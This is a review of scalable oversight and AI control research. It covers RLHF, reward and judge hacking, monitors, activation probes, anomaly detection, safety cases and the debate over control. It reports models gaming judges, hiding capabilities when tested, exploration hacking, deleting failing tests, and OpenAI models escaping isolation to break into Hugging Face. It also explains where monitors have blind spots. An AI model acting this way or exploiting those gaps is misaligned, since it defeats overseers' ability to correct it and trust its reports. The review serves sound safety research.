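# AI control and scalable oversight: research aims, kinds of project, and contributing from outside the frontier labs

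## Why capable AI systems are hard to supervise

Scalable oversight and AI control are two lines of research within AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Scalable oversight research looks for ways for people, or weaker AI systems, to correctly judge and train a system that knows more than they do. AI control research looks for ways to use a capable system safely even if nobody can trust it. Both are needed because companies train AI models by scoring what they produce and adjusting them toward whatever scores well. The people or programs that do the scoring make mistakes, and those mistakes become harder to find as models take on harder work.

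The volume of work that AI systems produce already makes them difficult to supervise. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. All three are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable models. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as its models write it.

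### Training on feedback

Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of a web page, and skill at that does not make it follow instructions. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF, with the help of 40 contractors, to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions better. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. They then compared several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate "reward model" to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. In the last step, GPT-3 answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last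 step used no human labels. Evaluators preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced some of them with a model's judgments. They generated two answers to each of a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful behavior, then asked a model which answer better fitted a principle from a short written list. They trained a reward model on these judgments in the usual way, and called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. AI supplied all the labels for harmlessness, but people still supplied those for helpfulness. In other versions of RLAIF, a language model reads each answer and gives the reward directly. In mathematics and programming, a program can instead check the final answer against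 an answer key or run the code against tests.

All of these methods assume a judge, human or machine, that can tell good answers from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) states this assumption for RLHF, which it describes as very effective as long as human evaluators can tell whether a model has behaved well. Its example of where the assumption fails is a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no reviewer could reliably check for safety or for faithfulness to the request. The learning algorithm works only from the judge's score, so if the judge passes a subtly wrong proof, training makes that kind of proof more likely, just as it would for a sound one.

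### Correct judgments and safe use

An early definition of scalable oversight, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), is getting safe behavior despite "limited access to the true objective function". The paper gives the example of a robot that cleans offices. Its designers want a result that would satisfy a user who spent a few hours inspecting the room. The user can recognize a clean office, but nobody can spend hours on every training example, so training has to rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

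*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis from the supervisor's time to the supervisor's ability. It addresses systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task", where extra hours of supervision may not help. A supervisor who lacks time can use careful evaluations sparingly and fill the gaps with quicker ones, roughly as Amodei and colleagues proposed, but one who lacks ability needs help judging. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge, is one way to provide that help. In practice the two shortages occur together, though Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before its content exceeds what experts can understand.

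Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* defines AI control as deploying AI systems with enough safeguards that the systems could not cause catastrophic harm even if they tried.

Suppose a company has a model write software for the company's servers. Oversight researchers want the reviewer's verdicts on the code to be right, because those verdicts shape the model's further training. If the reviewer wrongly praises a clumsy function, oversight has failed, even if the function endangers nobody. This can happen even when the model has no hostile aim, if training has rewarded wrong answers that look right. Control researchers start from the possibility that the model plants security holes on purpose, and test whether the monitoring and restrictions around it would prevent serious damage. Control can therefore succeed even if nobody has managed to train the model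 well.

### The proxy reward and the true reward

Anthropic describes the oversight problem using two rewards. The true reward, R*, is the score a perfect judge would give, while the proxy reward, R, is the score the actual judge gives. If the task is to answer questions correctly, R* measures whether an answer is correct, and R measures whether fallible annotators think it is. Training raises R, and its designers hope that R* will rise too.

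Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task well. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes. In another example, designers reward a robot for using bleach because heavy bleach use goes with good cleaning, and the robot pours bleach down the drain. When the errors are a judge's, this is called judge hacking. Anthropic compares it to a student who takes tests written by a less intelligent teacher and learns which flawed answers earn high marks.

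This can happen with a judge who is usually right. In an invented example, a judge assesses answers from two versions of a model, called "policies" in reinforcement learning, and accepts 95% of the correct answers from either one. Policy B gives fewer correct answers than policy A, but its wrong answers are more convincing.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are correct (R*) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
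| Share of wrong answers that the judge accepts | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Reward from correct answers | 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 | 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.570 |
| Reward from wrong answers | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.060 | 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.280 |
| Proxy reward (R) | 0.725 | 0.850 |

Training on R favors B, the worse policy. This would still happen if B's wrong answers were less persuasive, as long as the judge accepted more than about 39% of them. Testing the judge before training would give little warning, because its verdicts are right 90.5% of the time on A's answers, and B's answers, where that figure falls to 69%, appear only once training has moved toward B.

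Now let the judge err at random, so that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance, whichever policy produced it. Call that chance f, and call the share of correct answers that the judge rejects m. The average proxy reward is then

R = f + (1 − f − m) × R*

With m at 0.05 and f at 0.20 for both policies, A scores 0.725 and B scores 0.65. If f rises to 0.70 for both, A's lead shrinks from 7.5 points to 2.5, but A still wins by 0.875 to 0.85. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the general result for a widely used training algorithm. Under random errors, learning moves in the right direction when 1 − f − m is positive, meaning the judge does better than chance, and in the wrong direction when it is negative. B wins in the table only because the judge's error rate depends on what the policy writes.

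In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of random and systematic checker errors on training. They trained small open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download and retrain) on sums with long decimals, using a checker that knew the right answers, and then planted errors in the checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but left the final result much the same. Systematic errors did more damage. When the checker also rewarded any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. When the rewarded word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model began producing the word by writing Python-like code that was never run and then presenting an arbitrary number as the output.

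The overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. One checker accepted answers within a set tolerance on either side of the correct one, and learning stalled. When Egashira and colleagues allowed the tolerance on only one side, the initial error rate fell but the results got worse. Wrong rejections did far less harm than wrong acceptances. A checker that rejected every correct answer written in English initially rejected nearly all correct answers, but this only delayed training, because one of the models switched to Chinese.

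*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors and likewise concludes that their structure matters more than their rate. It adds that the harm from random errors is not always small. In one of those studies, flipping the reward on 40% of questions lowered one model's score on a mathematics benchmark by about four points, while another model collapsed at 30%.

The mistakes of real judges can often be exploited in the same way as planted errors. Gupta and Joshi report a training run in which the judge, a language model, tended to approve anything that began like a piece of reasoning. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". A better judge reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on medical and scientific questions with a judge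 that agreed with a stronger reference panel 92% of the time, but the panel unanimously rejected 15–21% of the points that the judge newly credited during medical training and 19–28% during science training.

The best-known evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead human judges is weaker than it first appeared. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check computer programs and answers to questions about long stories under a time limit. After RLHF, the evaluators' approval of the models' work rose by 6 to 14 points, while its correctness barely changed. That would be a real example of policy B. But Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report serious faults in the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The training software cut the stories so short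 that some 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question, and the reward model never received the story at all. When they fixed the faults and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

The critics reran one of the three training setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The study still supports the narrower claim that people accepted more wrong answers from models whose training reward was a poor guide to correctness, but it is not a good basis for estimating how often ordinary RLHF has that effect.

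### Measuring oversight with stand-ins

To detect reward hacking, a researcher has to compare R with R*, and in the cases that matter most nobody knows R*. Experiments therefore use tasks with a known correct answer, or ground truth. The experimenter hides it from the judge and uses it to check how well the judge did.

Bowman and colleagues based their experiment on sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts grade the results at the end. This puts the participants in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that someone can tell them afterward where they went wrong. Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by replacing the experts with multiple-choice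 questions that had known answers. Experimenters can also make a task harder for the participants artificially. For one task, Bowman and colleagues gave them five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small model. This removes the cost of recruiting people and gives quick results. It also works with any two models of unequal strength, so researchers do not need access to the most expensive ones.

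Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used the same kind of stand-in at Google DeepMind. They trained one Gemini model on mathematics problems while a smaller Gemini model, which they left unchanged, judged its answers. They had the answer key but kept it out of training, except in one comparison run. They reason that if such keys existed for the tasks that need oversight, developers would train on them. They used the key to find the point at which accuracy starts to fall while the judge's approval keeps rising.

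Results from such experiments often come as a "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The ceiling is usually the strong model's score when it is trained on ground truth. If the baseline is 60% correct, the ceiling 80% and the new method 70%, the method has recovered half of the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 1 means imperfect supervision did as well as perfect supervision, and a negative value means the method did worse than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues report a baseline of 72.63%, a ceiling of 77.30% and 74.74% for their method, which gives a PGR of about 45%.

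That figure is a gain of 2.1 percentage points. The gap is only 4.7 points, so a one-point change in the method's score would move the PGR by about 21 percentage points. Burns and colleagues also use a different baseline from Kenton and colleagues. The first is the weak supervisor's own score, and the second is the score of the same strong model after ordinary RLAIF, so equal PGRs from the two designs would not mean equal success.

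Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to people supervising superhuman systems. Burns and colleagues note that small models may make different mistakes from people, and that human errors may be easier for future systems to imitate than a weaker model's errors are for today's models. Their strong models had also been trained on a lot of human work at the level the tests required, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to draw out. Kenton and colleagues add that their judge and policy share similar architectures and training data, and that many important tasks lack the definite answers that mathematics has. But they also suggest that developers may come to use each generation of models to judge the training of the next, in which case a weaker model judging a stronger one would fairly represent how oversight will work.

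## What control research tries to establish

A developer who wants to deploy a powerful model needs a reason to believe that it will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's 2025 list of research directions gives three possible reasons. The model may lack the necessary capabilities, such as doing novel research or manipulating large numbers of people. It may have them but be aligned, meaning that it does not try to cause such harm. Or the developer may have safeguards that would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it, which is what control research tries to establish.

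### Why the other two grounds may run out

When Anthropic drew up the list, it was relying mainly on its models' limited capabilities. In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, still gave this as the main reason for considering Anthropic's models low-risk. Testers can check for a capability fairly directly by giving the model a dangerous task in a safe environment and seeing whether it fails. But this argument becomes harder to rely on as models become more capable.

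Alignment is harder to demonstrate. Anthropic says its own measurements cover fairly superficial properties, which is enough for chatbots but not for systems that will work in high-stakes settings nobody has anticipated. It asks what could justify widely releasing a model that can do extreme harm but generally avoids doing so in the laboratory. An aligned model would behave well in tests, but so would a misaligned model that recognized the tests and adjusted its behavior. This is already a practical difficulty. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, in an international statement of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus.

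A control argument avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on the model's aims. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also separates control from alignment in the research it funds. Its *Our priority research areas* covers how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they may attempt, and separately how to design systems that do not attempt them.

Control still depends on capability testing. Safeguards that would stop one model may not stop a stronger one, so the developer has to know roughly how strong the model is. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model that detects it is being tested may understate its harmful capabilities. The developer could then wrongly conclude that the model is harmless, or that weak safeguards are enough to contain it.

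### The range in which control applies

Anthropic considers control appropriate for models that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards but could not get around a careful developer's safeguards in a restricted environment. Less capable models do not need control to prevent a catastrophe, and more capable ones would defeat it.

The upper limit exists because the safeguards depend on people and on weaker AI models that those people have better reason to trust. In a passage quoted in the discussion of John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research*, advocates of control write that their approach needs a sufficiently small gap in ability between these overseers and the most capable systems. They mean "black-box" control, which does not rely on the model being aligned or on understanding its inner workings. They expect this to fail for "wildly superintelligent" systems, because overseers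 who cannot follow a system's work cannot tell sabotage from an honest design they do not understand.

How much a model can do also depends on what it can access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, explains how the company handles this. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access. During training it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not believe that alignment alone can yet prevent harm. When employees start using a model in their daily work, the model can access the internet, internal Slack messages and the company's source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. From then on OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment, which it tests beforehand. The control argument is therefore easiest to make while the model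 is isolated, and gets harder once the model does the work that makes it valuable.

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. It now monitors frontier models in nearly all uses and has its strongest models continually test the barriers around its research systems.

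### Monitoring what a model does

In behavioral monitoring, a second AI system reads the model's inputs and outputs and flags anything that looks harmful. Researchers build such monitors and measure how much harmful behavior they catch and how often they flag harmless behavior by mistake. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) reports that OpenAI monitors everything its Astra model does, including the reasoning the model writes out as it works. That reasoning helps only if it shows the model's real intentions, such as an intention to cheat, so OpenAI also tests how easy its models are to monitor.

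A monitor's average success rate can be misleading. Anthropic's central concern is that the monitor may fail in the same episodes in which the model behaves maliciously. For example, a hypothetical monitor misses 5% of harmful actions, and causing a disaster takes five such actions. If the misses are random and independent, the chance of missing all five is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. But if the monitor has the same 5% miss rate because it can't detect one kind of action, and all five are of that kind, it will miss them all. Systematic errors are therefore more dangerous than random ones, as they are in training.

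### Monitoring activations and detecting anomalies

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while producing an output. To monitor them, a researcher first records them in two conditions, for instance while the model writes secure code and while it writes code with security holes. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets of recordings apart, and runs the probe while the model works.

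Anthropic gives two reasons for thinking that probing a model's activations is promising. Activations correspond to the monitored model's own reasoning, so a probe may succeed where a weaker model reading the finished code would fail to understand it. Activations are also difficult for the model to control, whereas it can write code that hides a flaw. Researchers do not need a full account of how the model thinks, since they only have to detect the particular things they have decided to look for.

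A probe's main weakness is distribution shift, the difference between its training data and real use. Researchers usually have no examples of the model's own serious sabotage, so they create artificial ones. The probe may then learn to recognize something peculiar to those examples, such as a crude style, and miss sabotage that lacks it. Testing the probe on artificial examples kept out of training does not solve this, because they share the same peculiarity. Researchers have to show that the probe also works on dangerous outputs the model itself produces. Anthropic saw "signs of life" in this work but did not consider it reliable enough for products in everyday use. Outside researchers can contribute, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can record its activations.

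Anomaly detection looks for anything unusual, so it needs no examples of harm and can catch problems that a probe's designers did not think to look for. Researchers record what a model's inputs or activations are normally like, then flag those that are very different. Anthropic suggests running an anomaly detector beside an ordinary monitor. People would inspect and label the flagged cases, and the labels would help train the monitor on rare inputs it would otherwise have missed. A more ambitious version would compare two models and flag inputs where the stronger one has an understanding the weaker one lacks, and so behaves in a way the weaker one would not predict. Anthropic knew of no earlier work on that problem.

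Distribution shift causes a different problem for an anomaly detector. New customers bring new tasks, and the detector flags them because they are unfamiliar, even when they are harmless. Developers can update the detector's baseline with recent data, but it will then treat any misbehavior in that data as normal. It would also fail to flag a model that had misbehaved in the same way since recording began.

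### Measuring the reviewers

Alarms prevent harm only if someone responds to them correctly. Suppose a model takes a million actions in a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging one in every thousand harmless actions. Human reviewers would receive about 1,009 alarms, of which nine are real. A test of the monitor alone would show a 90% detection rate, but not how many of the nine real alarms a tired reviewer would dismiss along with the thousand false ones.

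Bodkin and colleagues discuss two ways of measuring oversight as a whole, both proposed by Chan and colleagues. In "oversight red-teaming", an organization directs an AI system to subvert its research, for example by trying to sabotage experiments, and checks whether its usual oversight would notice. In an "oversight effectiveness retrospective", the organization examines how much human and machine review known defects had received and how long they went undiscovered. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the first method, as described, mainly tests automated oversight and not whether people understand the work. The second produces results only after defects have slipped through. Neither method specifies how bad a result would have to be before a company should stop.

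The problem gets worse when AI systems do the reviewing. Bengio and colleagues report that frontier developers increasingly use AI internally to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, and ask for ways to verify that such oversight works.

### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument, based on results like these, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One based on control would have to identify how the model could cause a catastrophe in a particular deployment and show that the safeguards would prevent it. It would also have to show that the tests were demanding enough. If the people or models playing the attacker were less capable than the model, their failure to get past the safeguards would be weak evidence that the model would fail too.

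Bodkin and colleagues cite a published structure for such an argument, by Korbak and colleagues, but state that nobody has demonstrated a safety case of this kind. They say this in one sentence of a review of earlier work and don't describe a systematic search, and a company could have written a case without publishing it. Still, researchers have no known complete example to study. Developers already apply control techniques to AI agents in operation, before anyone is known to have completed a formal argument that this practice is safe.

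OpenAI moved toward requiring such arguments in the fall of 2026. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* held that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star". It doubted that AI could soon match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. In November, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases. It also requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. An internal advisory group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants the law to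 require developers to monitor for misaligned behavior and show that they have effective safeguards.

An incident that September showed why a safety case has to cover more than the monitor. An OpenAI agent in training on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot, although its environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company has a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but people still have to decide to give the order.

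### The objection that control guards against the wrong failure

In a January 2025 essay, Wentworth argues that control research does little to reduce the largest risks from AI. Such research concentrates on scheming, in which an AI system deliberately deceives its developers, and on the first AI systems capable of transforming research. Wentworth thinks most of the danger comes later, from much more capable systems.

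Advocates of control hope that the first such systems will help work out how to align their successors. In the path to disaster that Wentworth considers most likely, a company tries this with a model that is not scheming. The model produces alignment research that looks sound to the people checking it but is wrong, which Wentworth calls "slop". Nobody can safely test the research on a superintelligence, so the company believes the problem is solved, builds the more powerful system and discovers the mistake too late. Safeguards against sabotage would not have helped, because the model did not sabotage the research.

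One reader asked whether researchers could first test the AI systems on problems with checkable answers, such as old puzzles in physics. Wentworth replied that the same systems might solve those and still produce slop about alignment. Where answers are hard to verify, training favors those that appeal to evaluators' predictable biases, which is a form of reward hacking with alignment researchers as the judges. The objection is therefore a reason to pursue scalable oversight, at least if oversight methods can be made to work on alignment research. Wentworth accepts that several other areas of AI safety have similar problems.

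Another reader illustrated the disagreement with numbers. Suppose early systems carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 99% risk. The chance of surviving both is then 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%. If a billion dollars spent on control cuts the first risk to 5%, the chance of surviving both rises to 0.95%. If the same amount spent on alignment instead cuts the second risk to 98%, the chance rises to 1.8%. The reader concluded that both were worth funding, although the increase from alignment is 18 times as large. But the example assumes a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving either stage, and on that assumption money always does more good at the riskier stage. Someone who thought early systems were the greater danger would get the opposite ranking. The calculation also treats the two stages as independent, while advocates of control expect success in the first to improve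 the chances in the second.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control, replied that it "isn't a complete game plan" but was not persuaded that it should receive less than about 20% of safety research effort. On this view, preventing early AI systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research is valuable under many assumptions about what happens later. Others added that avoiding such disasters would leave more time to work on alignment. Shlegeris also counts getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of control, though researchers had mostly studied the simpler problem of preventing sudden catastrophes. Getting sound research out of a model that is not scheming falls outside his definition, so he does not claim that control would prevent the failure Wentworth describes.

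How much the extra time helps depends on what companies do with it. Critics in the discussion argued that companies would also use controlled AI systems to speed up the development of superintelligence, so alignment research would not catch up without an agreed pause. Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, but allowed that it might still be right. Another participant thought early systems could help build trustworthy successors, competent enough to take over safety research from people but not superintelligent, instead of having to solve the alignment of superintelligence themselves. This is an easier target, but someone would still have to judge whether the successors were trustworthy. Another worry was that preventing small disasters might remove the warnings that would make people take the larger danger seriously.

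Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two sides had identified but not debated their main disagreement, which was whether scheming in early systems is likely and hard to fix compared with other problems. OpenAI's September incident does not settle this, because the agent overstepped its limits while working on an assigned task, which is not evidence of a hidden plan. But the incident suggests that control is useful more widely than the debate assumed, since the kind of monitoring needed against a scheming model also caught one that may not have been scheming.

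## What the published agendas ask for

People will have to judge code and research that they do not fully understand, whether the larger danger is a scheming model or honest work that is wrong. Four published agendas show what researchers think is missing. The first is Anthropic's 2025 list of research directions, which covers both oversight and control. The second is the set of research priorities that the UK's AI Security Institute drew up for its Alignment Project, a £30 million funding program. The third is the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The fourth is the founding statement of Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 by researchers from the UK institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn.

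The agendas were written for different purposes, which affects what they are evidence of. Anthropic asked members of one team to describe problems they thought important, many of which the team has no capacity to work on. Resolution was recruiting staff and hoped to raise $100–150 million. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist at the UK institute, whose alignment team ran the Alignment Project, so agreement between the Resolution and Alignment Project agendas is weak evidence about the wider field. Bengio and colleagues looked for points of broad agreement, so the Singapore Consensus is useful for finding common ground but gives little help in choosing between rival approaches.

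### Improving a flawed signal

Anthropic describes three problems with rewarding models for work at the limits of human knowledge. Experts may disagree about the answer, which makes the reward noisy. Overseers may make systematic mistakes. Good verdicts may be too expensive to collect in large numbers because they require specialists or new experiments. Anthropic considers systematic mistakes the hardest case once a model is smart enough to exploit them. A model that can predict R − R*, the difference between the judge's score and the true one, can identify wrong answers that the judge will accept.

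Anthropic wants to use the model's own abilities to build a new proxy, R′, that is closer to R*. It suggests studying this on test problems that start from a student model and a known R*, so that researchers can measure whether R′ is an improvement.

Recursive oversight is one way to build R′. Developers start with an imperfect reward R, such as the approval of human evaluators, and train AI assistants on it. The assistants then help the evaluators, for instance by pointing out flaws in an answer. The evaluators' better-informed verdicts become R′. Developers can train new assistants on R′ to produce R″, and so on. They hope the help improves as fast as the models that need overseeing.

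Assistants may, however, inherit the blind spots of the people who trained them. Suppose, in an invented example, that evaluators miss 20 of every 100 flaws, and that each round of assistance uncovers half of those still missed. The number missed falls to 10, then 5, then 2.5. But if evaluators would not recognize 8 of the 20 even when an assistant pointed them out, the assistants get no reward for reporting those 8, and training does not teach them to look for such flaws. The number missed then falls to 14, then 11, then 9.5, and never drops below 8.

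Bengio and colleagues also point out that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems doing the overseeing. An assistant with aims of its own might hide flaws it could have reported. They suggest measuring how reliable a chain of overseers is when each system supervises a more capable one.

In its 2025 agenda, UK AISI's alignment team proposed a different response to systematic human error, which is to design a debate that still works if people are wrong about some small, unknown share of the questions. The procedure would check whether reversing the human answers to such a share could change the final result and, if so, report uncertainty instead of a verdict. This would show when a result depends too heavily on judgments that might be wrong, though it would not make the judge better. The team accepts that the approach still requires a big assumption about people, but a weaker one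 than assuming that their errors are unbiased.

### Avoiding the judgments people get wrong

Developers could also train only on tasks that people can judge well, and hope that the model applies what it learns to harder ones. Anthropic calls this easy-to-hard generalization, and gives the example of training a model on easy mathematics problems and testing it on difficult ones. In weak-to-strong generalization, the model trains on the tasks of interest, but with a weaker supervisor's faulty labels. Anthropic thinks easy-to-hard training may be especially useful where people's labels on the hard tasks would be systematically wrong, because the model never trains on those labels and so cannot learn to imitate their errors.

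The drawback is that easy tasks may not show what a model has learned. As UK AISI's *Learning Theory* explains, infinitely many functions can fit the same training data and differ on everything else. A model that answers correctly and a model that writes whatever its teacher would accept give the same answers on easy problems, where the teacher is right, and differ only on problems the teacher gets wrong. An experimenter can tell the two models apart by testing them on hard problems with known answers, but a developer who needs this method has no such answers to test against.

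Anthropic's other suggestion is to recognize honest answers without checking whether they are right. This may be possible if honest answers have something in common inside the model, whatever their subject. Researchers have found patterns in models' activations that track whether a statement is true, and have used them to classify or steer what models write. Anthropic wants to know when these techniques work, especially on models that have learned to give untruthful answers. A detector developed on statements that people can check might fail on such a model, because the detector could have learned to recognize what people believe rather than what the model represents as true.

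Bengio and colleagues distinguish dishonesty, in which a system asserts something contrary to what it internally "believes", from incompetence, in which it has failed to work out the truth. Even a perfect detector would catch only dishonesty.

UK AISI's alignment team nevertheless chose honesty as its first target. Many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and people could ask an honest system whether a proposed action would be dangerous. Honest systems could also do alignment research without sabotaging it. But the team acknowledges that an AI researcher "could be honest but wrong", which is close to the failure Wentworth fears most.

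### Dividing the problem by discipline

UK AISI built the Alignment Project around two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. In the agenda, it divides these questions into problems for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and advises readers to go straight to their own field.

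The alignment team's strategy was to sketch a safety case for a promising method, find the gaps in the argument, and turn each gap into a well-defined problem that an existing field could work on. It would then fund people with the right expertise who were not yet working on alignment. In its sketch for debate, a developer has to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
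- The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
- The systems will behave similarly in deployment.
- Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

A specialist can work on one claim without solving the others. The team thought there were already enough known problems for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment.

One of the learning theory problems concerns the first claim. Proofs about debate describe an equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy. Real training may stop short of that state, because it changes a model in small steps and can settle where no small change helps, although a larger one would. UK AISI asks whether researchers can use learning theory to tell when a model is stuck in this way. Training can also fall short through exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying strategies that training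 would reinforce. The alignment team also suggests an experiment in which researchers freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back.

UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* proposes building tests in which the judge sees only some of an AI agent's actions. The hidden actions stand in for work that a human overseer could not follow. For example, an agent might repair a program but delete a test it failed, while the judge sees only the repaired program and a favorable summary. The experimenter has the full record and can count how often the judge rewards bad work. Researchers can make the task harder for the judge by hiding more of the record, so they don't need a model more capable than people. For control, the same agenda proposes mock versions of a developer's computer systems in which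 models can attempt sabotage.

### How much theory can add

Resolution describes most of the frontier labs' approaches to alignment as "essentially reactive". The methods work, but they give little insight into whether or when they will fail. Developers can observe good behavior in training and tests, but they need a reason to expect the same behavior in long real-world tasks, where they don't control the conditions. Resolution calls for that reason before anyone trains a superintelligent system, since discovering a failure afterward could be too late.

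Resolution hopes to develop a better scientific account of how training shapes a network, which might allow developers to rule out some bad outcomes in advance. It also hopes to find an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method makes unsafe behavior tolerably rare if quantities such as training time and the amount of data are large enough. Such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms. None exists for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to produce one. It plans to prove results under simplifying assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. The proofs would not establish how close is close enough, so experiments would have to help answer that.

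Even a guarantee that held exactly would allow some errors. UK AISI expects proofs of this kind to guarantee correct behavior in all but a small fraction of cases, ε. If ε is 0.001, a system that gives a million answers can get about 1,000 wrong. Suppose 100 of the answers are critical, meaning that an error in one would cause serious harm. If the 1,000 errors fall at random, there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one is critical. But a system that could choose where to err could get all 100 critical answers wrong and still meet the guarantee. UK AISI regards this as the worst case for safety and lists it among its open problems.

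Anthropic mostly lists experiments, such as measuring how far a model generalizes or testing whether a probe still works on new data. UK AISI's alignment team thinks experiments on current models may not be enough on their own to establish safety, while full formal verification may be too hard. It sees asymptotic guarantees as a middle course and would combine them with evidence from models' behavior and internal workings. Bengio and colleagues list mathematical bounds on unsafe behavior as a research topic, but judge that current methods cannot give strong assurances about frontier systems.

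All four agendas therefore leave room for experiments, but they differ over whether experiments could ever be enough to justify training a much stronger system. Resolution makes a good case that they might not be, because the stronger system may differ from every system anyone has tested. It has not shown that theory can provide the missing justification, and it describes its own projects as bets, "all of which could fail".

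Resolution's answer is to pursue many bets at once. As an illustration, if ten independent bets each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Resolution's bets are not independent, however, because it is counting on AI to speed up work on all of them. Suppose this automation has a 50% chance of working in time, and each bet has a 20% chance of success if it does and none otherwise. Each bet still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 45%. Resolution also expects partial successes to complement one another, which would raise the chance of success. For example, debate is useless if training cannot reach its safe equilibria, but learning theory might show which equilibria training can reach.

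Resolution also argues that theory makes automated research easier to trust, because a claim then has to be both proved and supported by experiment. It cites the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and AI's progress in mathematics, including the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture. But choosing which theorem to prove takes judgment, and mistakes of judgment are hard to catch. Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time, even if none of the AI systems involved is scheming.

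### Which systems to prepare for

Resolution thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years and concentrates on preparing for it. It stays independent partly because, it says, researchers inside a frontier lab can find it hard to resist more urgent work on earlier systems. It also wants to be free to speak out if it finds only obstacles. Being independent means it has to negotiate for access to the strongest models, and that access may require expensive security.

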